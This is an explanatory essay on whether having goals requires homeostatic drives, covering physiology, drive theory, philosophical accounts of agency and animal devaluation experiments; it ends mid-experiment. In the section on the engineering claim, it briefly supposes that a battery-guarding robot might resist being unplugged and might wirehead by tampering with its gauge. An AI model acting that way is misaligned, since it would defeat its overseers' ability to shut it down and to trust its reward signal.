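# Does having goals require homeostatic drives, and do trained AI systems have them?

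## What goals, drives and homeostasis are

A goal is an outcome that a person or an animal acts to bring about. Many of an animal's goals come from the needs of its body. An animal that runs out of water, warmth or stored energy dies, and thirst, cold and hunger prompt it to act well before then. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how much having goals depends on such needs. Some hold that a system with no needs of its own can only imitate having goals. Others think that learning is enough, or behaviour that reliably ends in the same outcome. The dispute matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and developers have mostly not given them anything like hunger.

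### Homeostasis and set points

Homeostasis is the process of keeping an internal variable within a range by correcting deviations. An internal variable is a quantity inside an agent that changes over time and that the agent's actions can affect, such as body temperature or stored energy. For example, if a rat has not eaten since yesterday, its energy reserves have shrunk because its cells have kept burning fuel. The rat looks for food, eats, and stops when it has had enough.

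Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015), in *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, list five parts a homeostatic system must have: a sensor, a mechanism that establishes the normal range, an error detector that compares the sensor's reading with that range, a controller that interprets the error signal, and effectors, the organs that change the variable. For human blood glucose, the normal range is 70 to 110 milligrams per decilitre. The sensors are in the pancreas and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the effectors are the liver, fat tissue and muscle. Sensing the state of one's own body is called interoception.

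The set point is the value, or the centre of the range, that regulation defends. In a machine, as Modell and colleagues put it, the set point is whatever value the designer or operator wants, like the speed a driver chooses for a car's cruise control. In an animal nobody chooses it, and in most cases physiologists do not know which cells or molecules generate the reference signal. They infer a set point because the body behaves as though it had one. The value also changes, rising in a fever and going up and down over each day. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* (2018) disputes that blood glucose and calcium have set points at all. Applied to an animal, "set point" therefore describes where regulation settles rather than an identified part of the body.

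### Drive and allostasis

A drive measures how far internal variables are from their set points and changes what the system does. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the need, which is the deviation itself, from the drive, which links that deviation to behaviour. The rat's low reserves are a need, and they amount to a drive once they make it leave the nest and pass the water bottle to get to the food.

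Need and drive can move in opposite directions. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), the American psychologist Clark Hull wrote that the drive of an animal deprived of food rises roughly in a straight line for the first three hours and peaks at about 59 hours. It then falls, even though the need for food keeps growing, and by about 100 hours it has reached the threshold below which the animal does not respond. Hull attributed the decline to inanition, the exhaustion that comes with starvation. Later mathematical versions leave out the decline and let drive grow steadily with distance from the set point.

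Allostasis is regulation by prediction, in which an animal acts or adjusts its body before a deviation occurs. Rats eat to correct a shortage when their reserves are low, but they can also learn to eat extra when a long period without food is coming. Jarvandi, Booth and Thibault (2012), in *Reinforcement of anticipatory eating by short as well as long fasts*, reanalysed seven experiments in which rats had a distinctive food for about an hour and then no food for either 2 to 3 hours or 8 to 12.5 hours. Over repeated trials, the rats came to eat more before the long fast, with an average peak of 9.27 grams, compared with 6.23 grams before the short one. They were already a little hungry when they ate, because the experimenters had removed their ordinary food three hours earlier, but this was true before both kinds of fast, so present hunger cannot explain the difference. The rats may have eaten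 more to avoid the later shortage, or because eating more had eventually led to a comfortable state. The data fit both explanations.

The brain's hunger circuits can also respond before the body's energy reserves fall. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, recorded from a group of cells in the mouse hypothalamus whose activity makes mice seek food and eat. When the experimenters removed food at the start of the night, the cells became more active within an hour. Blood levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin, three hormones that reflect the body's energy state, had not yet changed significantly. In mice that had learned to poke a device with their noses to get pellets, activity jumped after pokes that produced nothing. The likely trigger was therefore failure to find food at mealtime. These hormones are not the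 body's only signals, but the timing is hard to reconcile with a system that responds only after reserves fall.

Starlings that can predict a food shortage don't necessarily eat more before it. In *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) put a green lining in the food bowls of eight birds an hour before each five-hour period without food. For another eight birds, the green lining predicted nothing. The researchers expected the warned birds to stock up, but they ate less during the warning and still lost less weight afterwards. This suggests that they cut their energy use in advance, although the researchers didn't measure it.

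Observers cannot always tell whether a bodily response corrects a change or anticipates one. Blood glucose often dips just before a meal, and some researchers have interpreted the dip as the shortage that triggers eating. Ramsay and Woods (2014) point out in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* that the dip can equally be a preparation for the meal, since the body releases insulin beforehand, which limits the rise in blood sugar that follows.

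### A short history of drive theory

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s for the coordinated responses by which a body regulates its vital variables. He chose "homeo-", similar, over "homo-", same, because he meant that the variables stay within a range. Ramsay and Woods trace the idea of a fixed set point to later borrowing from control engineering. Hull based a theory of learning on bodily need, in which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that closely precedes a drop in the signals of a need. This drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics then gathered examples of behaviour it explained poorly. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, cite animals that eat and drink before any detectable deficit.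 They also object that the theory could not explain the appeal of money, or of a light that predicts food, neither of which reduces a bodily need. The second objection is somewhat unfair to Hull, whose 1949 list of rules already includes one by which a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies reinforcement comes to reinforce behaviour itself. Anticipation was a deeper problem for the theory, and in 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer made it central to their alternative, allostasis. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, argues that allostasis is more efficient because prediction makes errors rarer and smaller, while homeostasis corrects them only after they occur.

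Ramsay and Woods count learned anticipation as part of homeostasis, and they cite critics who think the concept of allostasis adds nothing new to physiology. Much of this disagreement is about labels, but correcting a change and anticipating it are still worth distinguishing, because a system can do one without the other. An ordinary thermostat, for example, corrects the temperature but doesn't predict it.

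### Four features of a drive

The word "drive" is used for everything from a salt deficit to ambition, so deciding whether machines have drives requires a fixed test. A system has a drive if it has all four features below.

| Feature | Thermostat | Hungry rat |
|---|---|---|
| A variable that changes over time | Room temperature | Stored energy |
| A preferred range | Around the number the occupant picked | The range the rat's physiology defends |
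| An error signal that alters priorities among actions | An error signal, but only one action to trigger | Hunger puts finding food ahead of sleeping, exploring or hiding |
| Actions that restore the variable | Turning on the heating | Finding and eating food |

The thermostat doesn't meet the condition in the third row. It registers an error, but it can only heat or not heat, so it has no needs to rank. Much of the body's own regulation doesn't meet the condition either. When blood oxygen drops, breathing speeds up by a more or less fixed route, which is homeostasis without a drive. The rat does have to rank its needs, because it has several and cannot forage and hide at once. In Sterling's account, the brain does this ranking and weighs opportunities against dangers. The error can also be predicted, as when the rat eats ahead of a fast.

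The test deliberately does not require a system to be alive. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops cleaning to recharge when its battery runs low meets all four conditions: its charge falls with use, its software defines an acceptable level, a low reading gives docking priority over cleaning, and docking restores the charge. Many people would still hesitate to say that the machine needs anything, perhaps because an engineer chose the acceptable level, or because a flat battery does not kill a vacuum cleaner. Those are serious reasons, but they concern where a drive comes from and what depends on it. Including them in the definition would decide in advance whether a machine can have a drive.

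### Rewards, policies and language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The rule that the agent learns for choosing its actions is called its policy. In ordinary RL the designer decides in advance what earns reward, and Yoshida and colleagues criticise the theory for treating this choice as largely arbitrary. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead defines reward as a reduction in drive, so food earns a large reward when the agent is hungry and a negative one when it is overfed. The agent also learns to anticipate its needs, because it learns to reduce the sum of its deviations over time. If a cue predicts a shortage, the agent can slightly overshoot its set point now, as long as this deviation is smaller than the one it prevents.

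Reward, which is easily confused with a drive, changes the policy during training. Developers can turn it off afterwards, and the policy will run as before. A drive is part of the agent's current state and changes what it does now. A chess program trained with a reward for winning need not contain any quantity that runs low.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained in two stages. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and with RL, where the reward may come from ratings by people or another model, or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Neither stage gives the model a variable to keep in range unless someone adds one. A model working on a long task may still have a shrinking budget, but whether such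 a quantity ever acts as a drive is an empirical question.

In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues a goal in new situations, but that goal matched the intended one only during training. If every parcel in a delivery robot's training went to a house with a red door, the robot may learn to seek out red doors and later carry a parcel competently to the wrong address.

### Three claims about goals and drives

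Someone who denies that AI has goals because it has no needs could mean that goals require needs by definition, or that goals arise only from needs. People who favor giving machines needs often add a third claim, that artificial drives are good engineering. These claims are logically separate. Goals might require needs by definition even if artificial drives made robots worse, and drives might be good engineering even if goals can arise without them.

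The constitutive claim is that having a goal consists in serving one's own needs. Its defenders usually have in mind a self-maintaining system, one whose own activity keeps it in existence, as an organism's metabolism does. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, note that all living systems must regulate themselves to maintain themselves. A thesis about goals requires a further, philosophical step, which *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (2015) comes close to taking when it describes autonomous systems that pursue goals they have defined for themselves. If the constitutive claim is right, a language model that books a flight is engaged in goal imitation, meaning that its behaviour looks goal-directed but it lacks the internal organization that the theory requires for a goal. The evidence consists mainly of arguments and test cases, because two people could agree on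 every measurement of the flight-booking model and still disagree about whether it has a goal. Experiments can still make the claim harder to defend by finding systems without needs that match animals in every other respect that seemed to matter.

The causal claim is that drives are needed to produce goals, whether in an animal's development or in an agent's training. Researchers can test this with outcome devaluation, which means making an outcome less valuable to an agent and then checking whether it stops acting to get it. For example, they can let a rat eat its fill of one food and see whether it still presses the lever for that food. They can also study people whose sense of their own body is impaired, or train artificial agents with no drive and look for goals anyway. One clear case of a goal that arose without a drive would refute the claim, whereas more examples of goals that arose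 from drives would show only that drives are one way to produce them. The test for a goal must not mention needs, because that would fix the answer before the experiment begins.

The engineering claim is that building drives into AI would make it more capable or safer. Yoshida and colleagues hope for greater capability, in the form of more autonomous and robust learning. The relevant evidence comes from comparing agents that differ only in whether they have the drive. Capability and safety need to be measured separately, because a drive can improve one without improving the other. For example, a robot that guards its battery may finish more jobs but also resist anyone who tries to unplug it. It may also wirehead, which means manipulating its own reward signal or inputs instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. A robot rewarded for battery charge could do this by tampering with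 the gauge.

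## Arguments over whether goals require a self-maintaining system

The constitutive claim, that having a goal consists in serving one's own needs, gets most of its appeal from the idea of failure. If a pocket calculator shows 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, it has made a mistake only because people wanted the right answer. Nothing has gone wrong for the calculator. If a bacterium swims into poison, it dies, and this is bad for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching. Defenders of the claim think that a system has goals only if things can go wrong for it in this way. Their argument, at its strongest, has three premises:

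1. A goal implies a standard of success, and this standard belongs to the system that has the goal.
2. Only a system that can fail to persist, and whose own activity prevents that failure, has a standard of its own.
3. Trained AI systems do not maintain themselves.

It follows that an AI system succeeds or fails only by the standards of its developers and users. The goals it appears to pursue are theirs, and it only imitates pursuing them.

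The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise. If it is sound, a system needs more than a drive to have goals of its own. The robot vacuum cleaner passes the four-part test for a drive, but it would have no goals of its own either, because people build it, repair it and pay for its electricity.

### Why self-maintenance might matter

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, ties goals to the way living cells work. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by moving substances across its membrane. The membrane itself consists of fats and proteins that the metabolism made. These processes depend on one another and together keep the cell going, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. Jaeger concludes that an organism's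 primary goal is to go on existing and that nobody had to give it this goal. A program, by contrast, runs on instructions, data and a computing environment that people supplied. People also chose a language model's training objective, however broad it may be.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test ChatGPT against three conditions for agency. The system must produce or sustain itself, its norms must arise from what keeps it going, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It builds its own membrane and metabolism, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it adjusts its movements accordingly. ChatGPT fails the first condition because people build and run it. It fails the second because its norms come from an error measure that engineers chose, and nothing in it degrades when it does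 badly. The result for the third is mixed. ChatGPT waits for a prompt, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and the software that turns language models into agents extends this loop.

Barandiaran and Almendros also cite ChatGPT's failure to notice its own mistakes unless a user asks about them. This observation is now out of date. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes coding agents that test their own work and try again when a plan fails. But this self-correction doesn't answer the main objection, because the tests still measure success by what the user wanted.

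Hamidi and Deacon (2025) make the same criticism of RL agents in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that an agent that gets its reward function from an engineer has norms that are "borrowed, not generated". Engineers sometimes reward agents for curiosity so that the agents explore without further instructions, but Hamidi and Deacon argue that this only replaces one human-designed objective with another.

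The 2026 workshop paper *AGI Needs Hunger* attributes current AI's lack of motivation to the absence of metabolic scarcity, the pressure on every organism to keep finding energy. It proposes an "artificial hunger" that it says would produce real agency, self-directed learning and even consciousness. This requirement is much weaker than Jaeger's. If a shortage inside a computer is enough, a machine can have goals without manufacturing itself, and engineers could remove the barrier.

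### Goals that work against survival

A goal doesn't have to serve survival. People pursue goals when they smoke, climb dangerous mountains or starve themselves for political causes, even though doing so puts their lives at risk.

Jaeger deals with such cases in a footnote. Most self-sacrifice in nature benefits offspring, relatives or other members of the species, so evolution can explain it. Suicide is an exception, and Jaeger remarks that it takes considerable effort to overcome the survival instinct. These points address how such behaviour arises or why it is rare, but not what counts as success for a hunger striker. She succeeds if the government gives in, even if the strike kills her. So at least some goals have a standard of success other than survival, and premise 2 is false if it means that all of a system's standards come from its need to persist.

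Defenders can adopt a weaker version of the claim, in which only a self-maintaining system can have goals, but once it has some, it can acquire others that have nothing to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros explain these other goals through habits. Acting on a habit strengthens it, so a person's habits form a network that sustains itself. Norms then arise from keeping this network, which is the person's identity, intact. For example, someone who identifies as a philosopher wants to write a good paper, although no bodily need depends on it. The account also fits the hunger striker, since she may be protecting her identity at the expense of her body.

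However, this defense weakens the case against machines having goals. If self-sustaining habits can create norms, metabolism is not essential, and whether software could have such habits is a factual question. A language model whose weights stay fixed during use does not have them, because its actions do not change its dispositions. A system that kept learning from its own actions, and could lose its habits if it stopped exercising them, would come closer.

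Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, treat survival as one difficult, long-running goal among others. The fact that all known intelligent agents are organisms doesn't show that an intelligent agent has to be one. They expect that a complex enough goal in a complex enough digital environment could replace survival. Their subject is intelligence, and they would call a program intelligent even if it cared about nothing and only followed instructions. Jaeger could accept that such a program is competent and still deny that the goal is the program's own.

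### Standards from selection and standards from training

Natural selection determined the body temperature a rat defends, because ancestors with worse set points left fewer offspring. Training shapes a neural network in a similar way, by keeping changes that raise reward and undoing those that lower it. If the network's standards are not its own because they come from a process it didn't control, the same seems true of the rat's.

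Hamidi and Deacon take this objection seriously and ask what explains the reward. Standard RL takes the reward as given, homeostatic theories trace it to set points, and evolution explains the set points. But evolution can only work on things that already survive and reproduce, so it cannot explain where those came from. They think the explanation ends with a physical process that keeps itself going while everything around it runs down.

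Hamidi and Deacon's model of such a process is a hypothetical virus-like particle that combines two chemical processes. In one, catalysts speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone uses up its materials and stops, but together they last because the container holds the catalysts in place and the catalysts supply the material for repairing the container. Hamidi and Deacon count this particle as a minimal agent because it can succeed or fail at persisting. They don't count a candle flame, because it only uses up the fuel that sustains it.

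This may explain how the first standards arose without a designer, but it doesn't distinguish rats from networks, because every trained network also has a history that leads back to self-maintaining systems, through the engineers who built it. A better candidate for the difference is that the rat is still maintaining itself now. The argument then depends on premise 2, and on why persisting should count as success. When a flame goes out, nobody would say that it has failed. The particle differs physically from the flame because it rebuilds the structure it depends on, but it takes a further step to call the particle's end a failure and the flame's end a mere event. The whole argument depends on that step, and no measurement of the two could justify it.

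Hamidi and Deacon also see a difference in form between biological needs and rewards. Body temperature and stored energy have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep them within bounds rather than maximize anything. Suppose an animal must gather food while keeping its average risk below the limit for survival. Its best policy may be to forage half the time, at random. But an agent that maximizes the average of a single reward always has a best policy without randomness, so no such reward can fully express the animal's goal. This is a good objection to the idea that every goal is a reward to maximize. It doesn't show that machines borrow their goals, because engineers can also train agents under constraints, and a constraint that an engineer chose is as borrowed as a reward.

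Everyday cases suggest that the source of a goal doesn't determine whose goal it is. A courier gets the address from a dispatcher, but reaching it is still the courier's goal. Defenders of the self-maintenance argument can answer that the courier has reasons of her own for taking the job, such as paying the rent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a test of ownership that doesn't require a system to be alive. Under this test, an agent's actions and goals must always reflect what it has learned and achieved as an individual, along with its abilities and surroundings. They conclude that language models are not agents yet, though they think that combining existing designs might produce one. Single-celled organisms also fail the test, including the bacterium that Barandiaran and Almendros use as their standard example of an agent, because the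 way they react depends on their species rather than on individual experience.

### A simulated metabolism

It is easy to give a program something like a metabolism. The 2026 preprint *Metabolic Self-Organization* describes a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a finite energy budget that shrinks as the model generates text. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have similarly proposed robots with vulnerable bodies. If an energy budget that can run out were enough for a system to have goals, self-maintenance would be a missing feature that developers could add rather than a limit on AI.

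Jaeger accepts that programs can reproduce the dynamics of self-production, but denies that this is enough. He notes that the possibility has been known since John von Neumann's work on cellular automata, grids of squares that change by simple rules. But computers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, whereas in a cell each continually produces the other. A simulated cell can die without harming the computer. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, make a related point about consciousness, using the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. One could similarly argue that a system simulating hunger isn't actually hungry.

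A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and a program that simulates a chess player really does play chess. If a goal is whatever steers behaviour towards an outcome, then having a goal is like playing chess, and a simulation that does the steering has one. The rainstorm example therefore helps only those who already believe that a goal depends on the physical make-up of the system.

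Ma and Narayanan imagine a language agent that earns money online by selling code fixes and small programs, with a human helper who transfers funds and passes identity checks. They assume its computing is free. The case would be harder if the agent had to pay for its server out of its earnings and its operator would delete it when the money ran out. Its activity would then keep it in existence, and it could fail. Jaeger could object that the agent doesn't make its own parts. But some patients stay alive only because of machines and nurses, and they still have goals.

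The case shows that "self-maintaining" is ambiguous. It could mean manufacturing one's own parts or securing one's own continued existence. No AI system manufactures its own parts, so premise 3 is true on the first reading, but it's hard to see why goals should depend on manufacturing. The second reading has a more plausible link to goals, but engineers could soon build an AI system that meets it, which would make premise 3 false. The argument needs premise 3 and the premise that goals require self-maintenance to be true on the same reading.

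### Learning as the source of goals

The American philosopher Fred Dretske based agency on learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions on behaviour: an internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings, the system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system enters the state that red pellets cause. The state now triggers pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief. A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates cold and turns on the heating, but on this theory it doesn't act, because an engineer built in the connection instead of the thermostat learning it.

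Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" in response to them because of that correlation. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin attributes this to supervised learning, in which the feedback is the correct output for each input. AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the situations it faces next, and it has to learn to exploit this to earn much reward.

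Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games using only the screen and the score. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After each move, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose moving left earns nothing now but leads to a position worth 10 points, the discount is 0.9, and the current estimate for moving left is 2. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises. Over many games, the estimates also rise for earlier moves that make later points possible. DQN comes to choose those moves because of what they lead to. For Butlin, this is what it takes to have a goal.

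This account rules out a robot that engineers programmed to get through one particular maze, because its useful moves don't come from learning. The account includes an RL agent that has stopped learning, since its past training still explains what it does. Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that RL systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead may act for reasons.

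On Butlin's account, whether a language model has goals depends on how it was trained. When a model learns to predict text, its predictions don't change the text it sees next, so Butlin denies that this training alone creates a goal. He adds that a language model could write one sentence for the sake of a later one only if its training let its outputs affect its inputs and gave it some way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on long tasks appears to meet both conditions, for example when an agent learns to open a file because this helps it fix a program later.

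The account also answers the charge that trained systems' goals are borrowed. Philosophers of biology widely accept that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. Butlin argues that learning from feedback can also create standards, because it too preserves features for their effects. A heart has only a function because it is a part, whereas RL gives a whole system a goal by shaping how it acts over time, and needs play no role in this.

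Butlin's view that agency depends on a system's history has an odd consequence. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a network to copy every move DQN would make. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, because its training took no account of what the moves were for. But the two systems play identically, so it would make no difference to an opponent which one had the goal.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

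The philosopher Daniel Dennett would treat DQN and its copy alike. In his view, we can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals. He called this last approach the intentional stance. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung says that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. The best way to predict a chess program's moves may be to assume that it wants to capture the queen. Saying that a pocket calculator wants to get sums right doesn't help, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.

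If Dennett is right, a system that reliably acts as if it had a goal, in new situations and despite obstacles, has that goal, so a system can hardly imitate having a goal without having it. Goals are still objective on this view, because anyone can find the patterns in the system's behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case, because saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts no more than saying that it turns on the heating below 20 degrees.

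Goldstein and Levinstein apply this approach to language models and reach no firm conclusion. Some of the evidence they cite comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer. ChatGPT-4 did not change its offers, but it asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer. Coding agents are stronger evidence. They break a large task into parts, work across many files, and try another approach when something fails. It's hard to describe this behavior without mentioning what they are trying to do.

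Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these agents' goals, that each session starts without memory of the last, and that small changes in wording can change behaviour a lot. If goals are patterns in behaviour, it doesn't matter that users start them. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because a goal that disappears when someone rephrases a question is of little use for predicting behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. Researchers could test these suggestions, because they predict different behaviour across conversations.

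Representationalists require more than behaviour. They hold that a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and helps produce action in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether a system has such states when the system is a language model, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside it.

### Degrees, feedback and frames of reference

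Dung accepts Dennett's test as a minimum and treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (acting without outside prompting, and relying on learning), efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons that one can reflect on). A person who is paralysed except for her eyes scores low on efficacy and high on everything else. A game-playing RL agent has goals, starts its own moves and can plan, but it affects only a virtual world. Dung grants a language model the goal of predicting text accurately, but no autonomy or efficacy unless developers extend it. Many developers have now done so by connecting models to tools that let them change things directly.

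Dung argues that higher goal-directedness requires a system to represent outcomes and their value separately from the actions that lead to them. Outcome devaluation experiments test for this in animals. Dung's profile is more informative than a yes or no, but it can't refute the self-maintenance argument because Dung assumes that artificial agents are possible. Dung's reason is that a theory that excluded them could not describe how they differ from one another. That is a sensible way to choose a research tool, but Jaeger would say that the profile only describes differences among imitations of agents.

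In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) argues that evolution cannot equip an organism in advance for every situation, so some organisms have evolved as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how best to reach them in the circumstances, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A thermostat has the core of such a system, a target and a corrective loop, but it makes no decisions. The target needn't be a state of the body. A hawk chasing a pigeon is reducing the distance between them, and a loop of this kind can run without any internal variable that must stay in range. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) describes a series of increasingly complex forms of agency on the evolutionary line to humans, and suggests that AI designers could learn from them.

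Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that there is no single correct answer to whether a thermostat has a goal. They start from much the same definition of agency as Barandiaran and Almendros, and claim that every part of it depends on an observer's choices. The observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful, and how much a system must change its behaviour to count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output fits the description "its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone cannot rule out such descriptions. For instance, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. They call the observer's set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that a thermostat can be an agent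 in one frame and not in another.

Hamidi and Deacon would reject this for living things. Their virus-like particle builds its own container, so the line between it and its surroundings exists whether or not an observer draws one. This is a fair reply about boundaries, but it is less convincing about goals. The self-maintenance argument was supposed to prove that persisting is the outcome that matters, and someone still has to decide that. Abel and colleagues' account also has a gap, because it leaves open how to choose a frame. Someone who wants to know what a delivery robot will do next has good reason to choose a frame that predicts its behaviour, but a different frame may be needed to tell whether the robot can be harmed.

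The table compares the accounts. Entries in italics are applications of an account's definition to a case that its author does not decide.

| Account | What a goal requires | Is a drive necessary? | Thermostat | Game-playing RL agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance (Jaeger; Barandiaran and Almendros; Hamidi and Deacon) | A system whose own activity keeps it in existence | Self-maintenance is necessary, and a drive alone is not enough | *No goal* | No goal of its own | No goal of its own |
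| *AGI Needs Hunger* | Internal pressure to secure energy | Yes | *No goal* | *No goal without artificial hunger* | No real agency without artificial hunger |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Actions and goals that reflect the system's individual history, abilities and surroundings | No | *No goal* | *Probably no goal of its own* | Not an agent yet |
| Dretske | Learned behaviour that depends on what an internal state indicates | No | No goal | *Goal* | *Goal, since prediction training is enough* |
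| Butlin | Learning that is sensitive to how actions lead to later reward | No | *No goal* | Goal | No goal from text prediction alone; *goal after suitable RL* |
| Dennett | A pattern in behaviour that attributing a goal helps to predict | No | *Borderline* | *Goal* | *Goal, where behaviour is stable enough* |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Stable dispositions to act, or internal states that represent outcomes and guide action | No | *No goal* | *Possibly* | Open |
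| Dung | At minimum, states that the system seeks in varied situations and despite disturbance | No | *Very low degree at most* | Goal, with some autonomy and planning | Minimal goal; no autonomy or efficacy without additions |
| Tomasello | Feedback control with a target, a choice of means and monitoring | *No* | *Has the loop but no choice of means* | *Goal, if it monitors its results* | *Goal, if it works in a loop that lets it check results* |
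| Abel and colleagues | A reference frame in which the system counts as pursuing a meaningful goal | *Only in frames that demand one* | Depends on the frame | *Depends on the frame* | *Depends on the frame* |

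## Animal experiments on goals and bodily needs

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers pressing. The behavior looks the same in both cases until something changes, so psychologists distinguish the two causes by making a change and watching how the rat responds. Some experiments change the rat's bodily needs and others don't, which makes them relevant to the causal claim that goals arise only from drives.

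### Goal-directed actions and habits

By the standard definition, from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, an action is goal-directed if it depends both on whether the action causes the outcome and on how much the animal currently values the outcome. *GOALIATH* describes a closely related pair of criteria from Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson, the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A habit meets neither criterion. In the usual explanation, past rewards have strengthened a link between a cue and a response, so the cue triggers the response whether or not the animal still wants the outcome.

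Experimenters test whether an action depends on its effect by breaking the link between the two. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, explains the method with two probabilities, the chance of getting the outcome after the action and the chance of getting it without the action. Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets until the chance is also 10% in the seconds without a press. The pellets taste the same, but pressing now gains the rat nothing, so a goal-directed rat stops. If pellets become more likely without a press than with one, pressing reduces the amount of food the rat gets, and it should stop even sooner.

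Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on its outcome's value. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, who trained animals to press a lever for a reward and then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, those with moderate training pressed it less.

The final test must be run without any reward. If the lever still delivered the food, a rat acting purely from habit could learn that pressing now led to something nasty and gradually stop. When no food arrives, a rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned at different times, that the lever brings this food and that this food makes it sick. All animals press less and less when no food comes, so experimenters need a comparison. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which a rat learns to press a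 lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then eats its fill of one of them. A goal-directed rat switches to the action that earns the other food, but a rat that was merely sluggish after a meal would not.

### Devaluation and overtraining

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, compared short and long training in 27 mice. They held each mouse's head still, which will later allow them to film its brain cells, and put two levers within reach of its paws. The experiment went as follows:

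1. Each press on one lever produced a tone and a droplet of Ensure, a nutritional drink, in either chocolate or vanilla. The other lever did nothing. A mouse moved on once it had pressed 50 times in an hour on two days in a row, which took about five days on average.
2. Rewards then became unpredictable. A press paid off only after a varying interval, which averaged 15 seconds for one day and 30 seconds after that. One group spent two days on the 30-second schedule and the other spent seven.
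3. Before a test, each mouse could drink as much Ensure as it liked for 45 minutes. On one test day it got the flavour it had worked for, and on another day it got the other flavour. The mice drank similar amounts on both days, so they were about equally full, but only on one of them had they just had their fill of the flavour they had been earning.
4. Immediately afterwards, the mouse had the levers for 10 minutes, with no tone and no drink.

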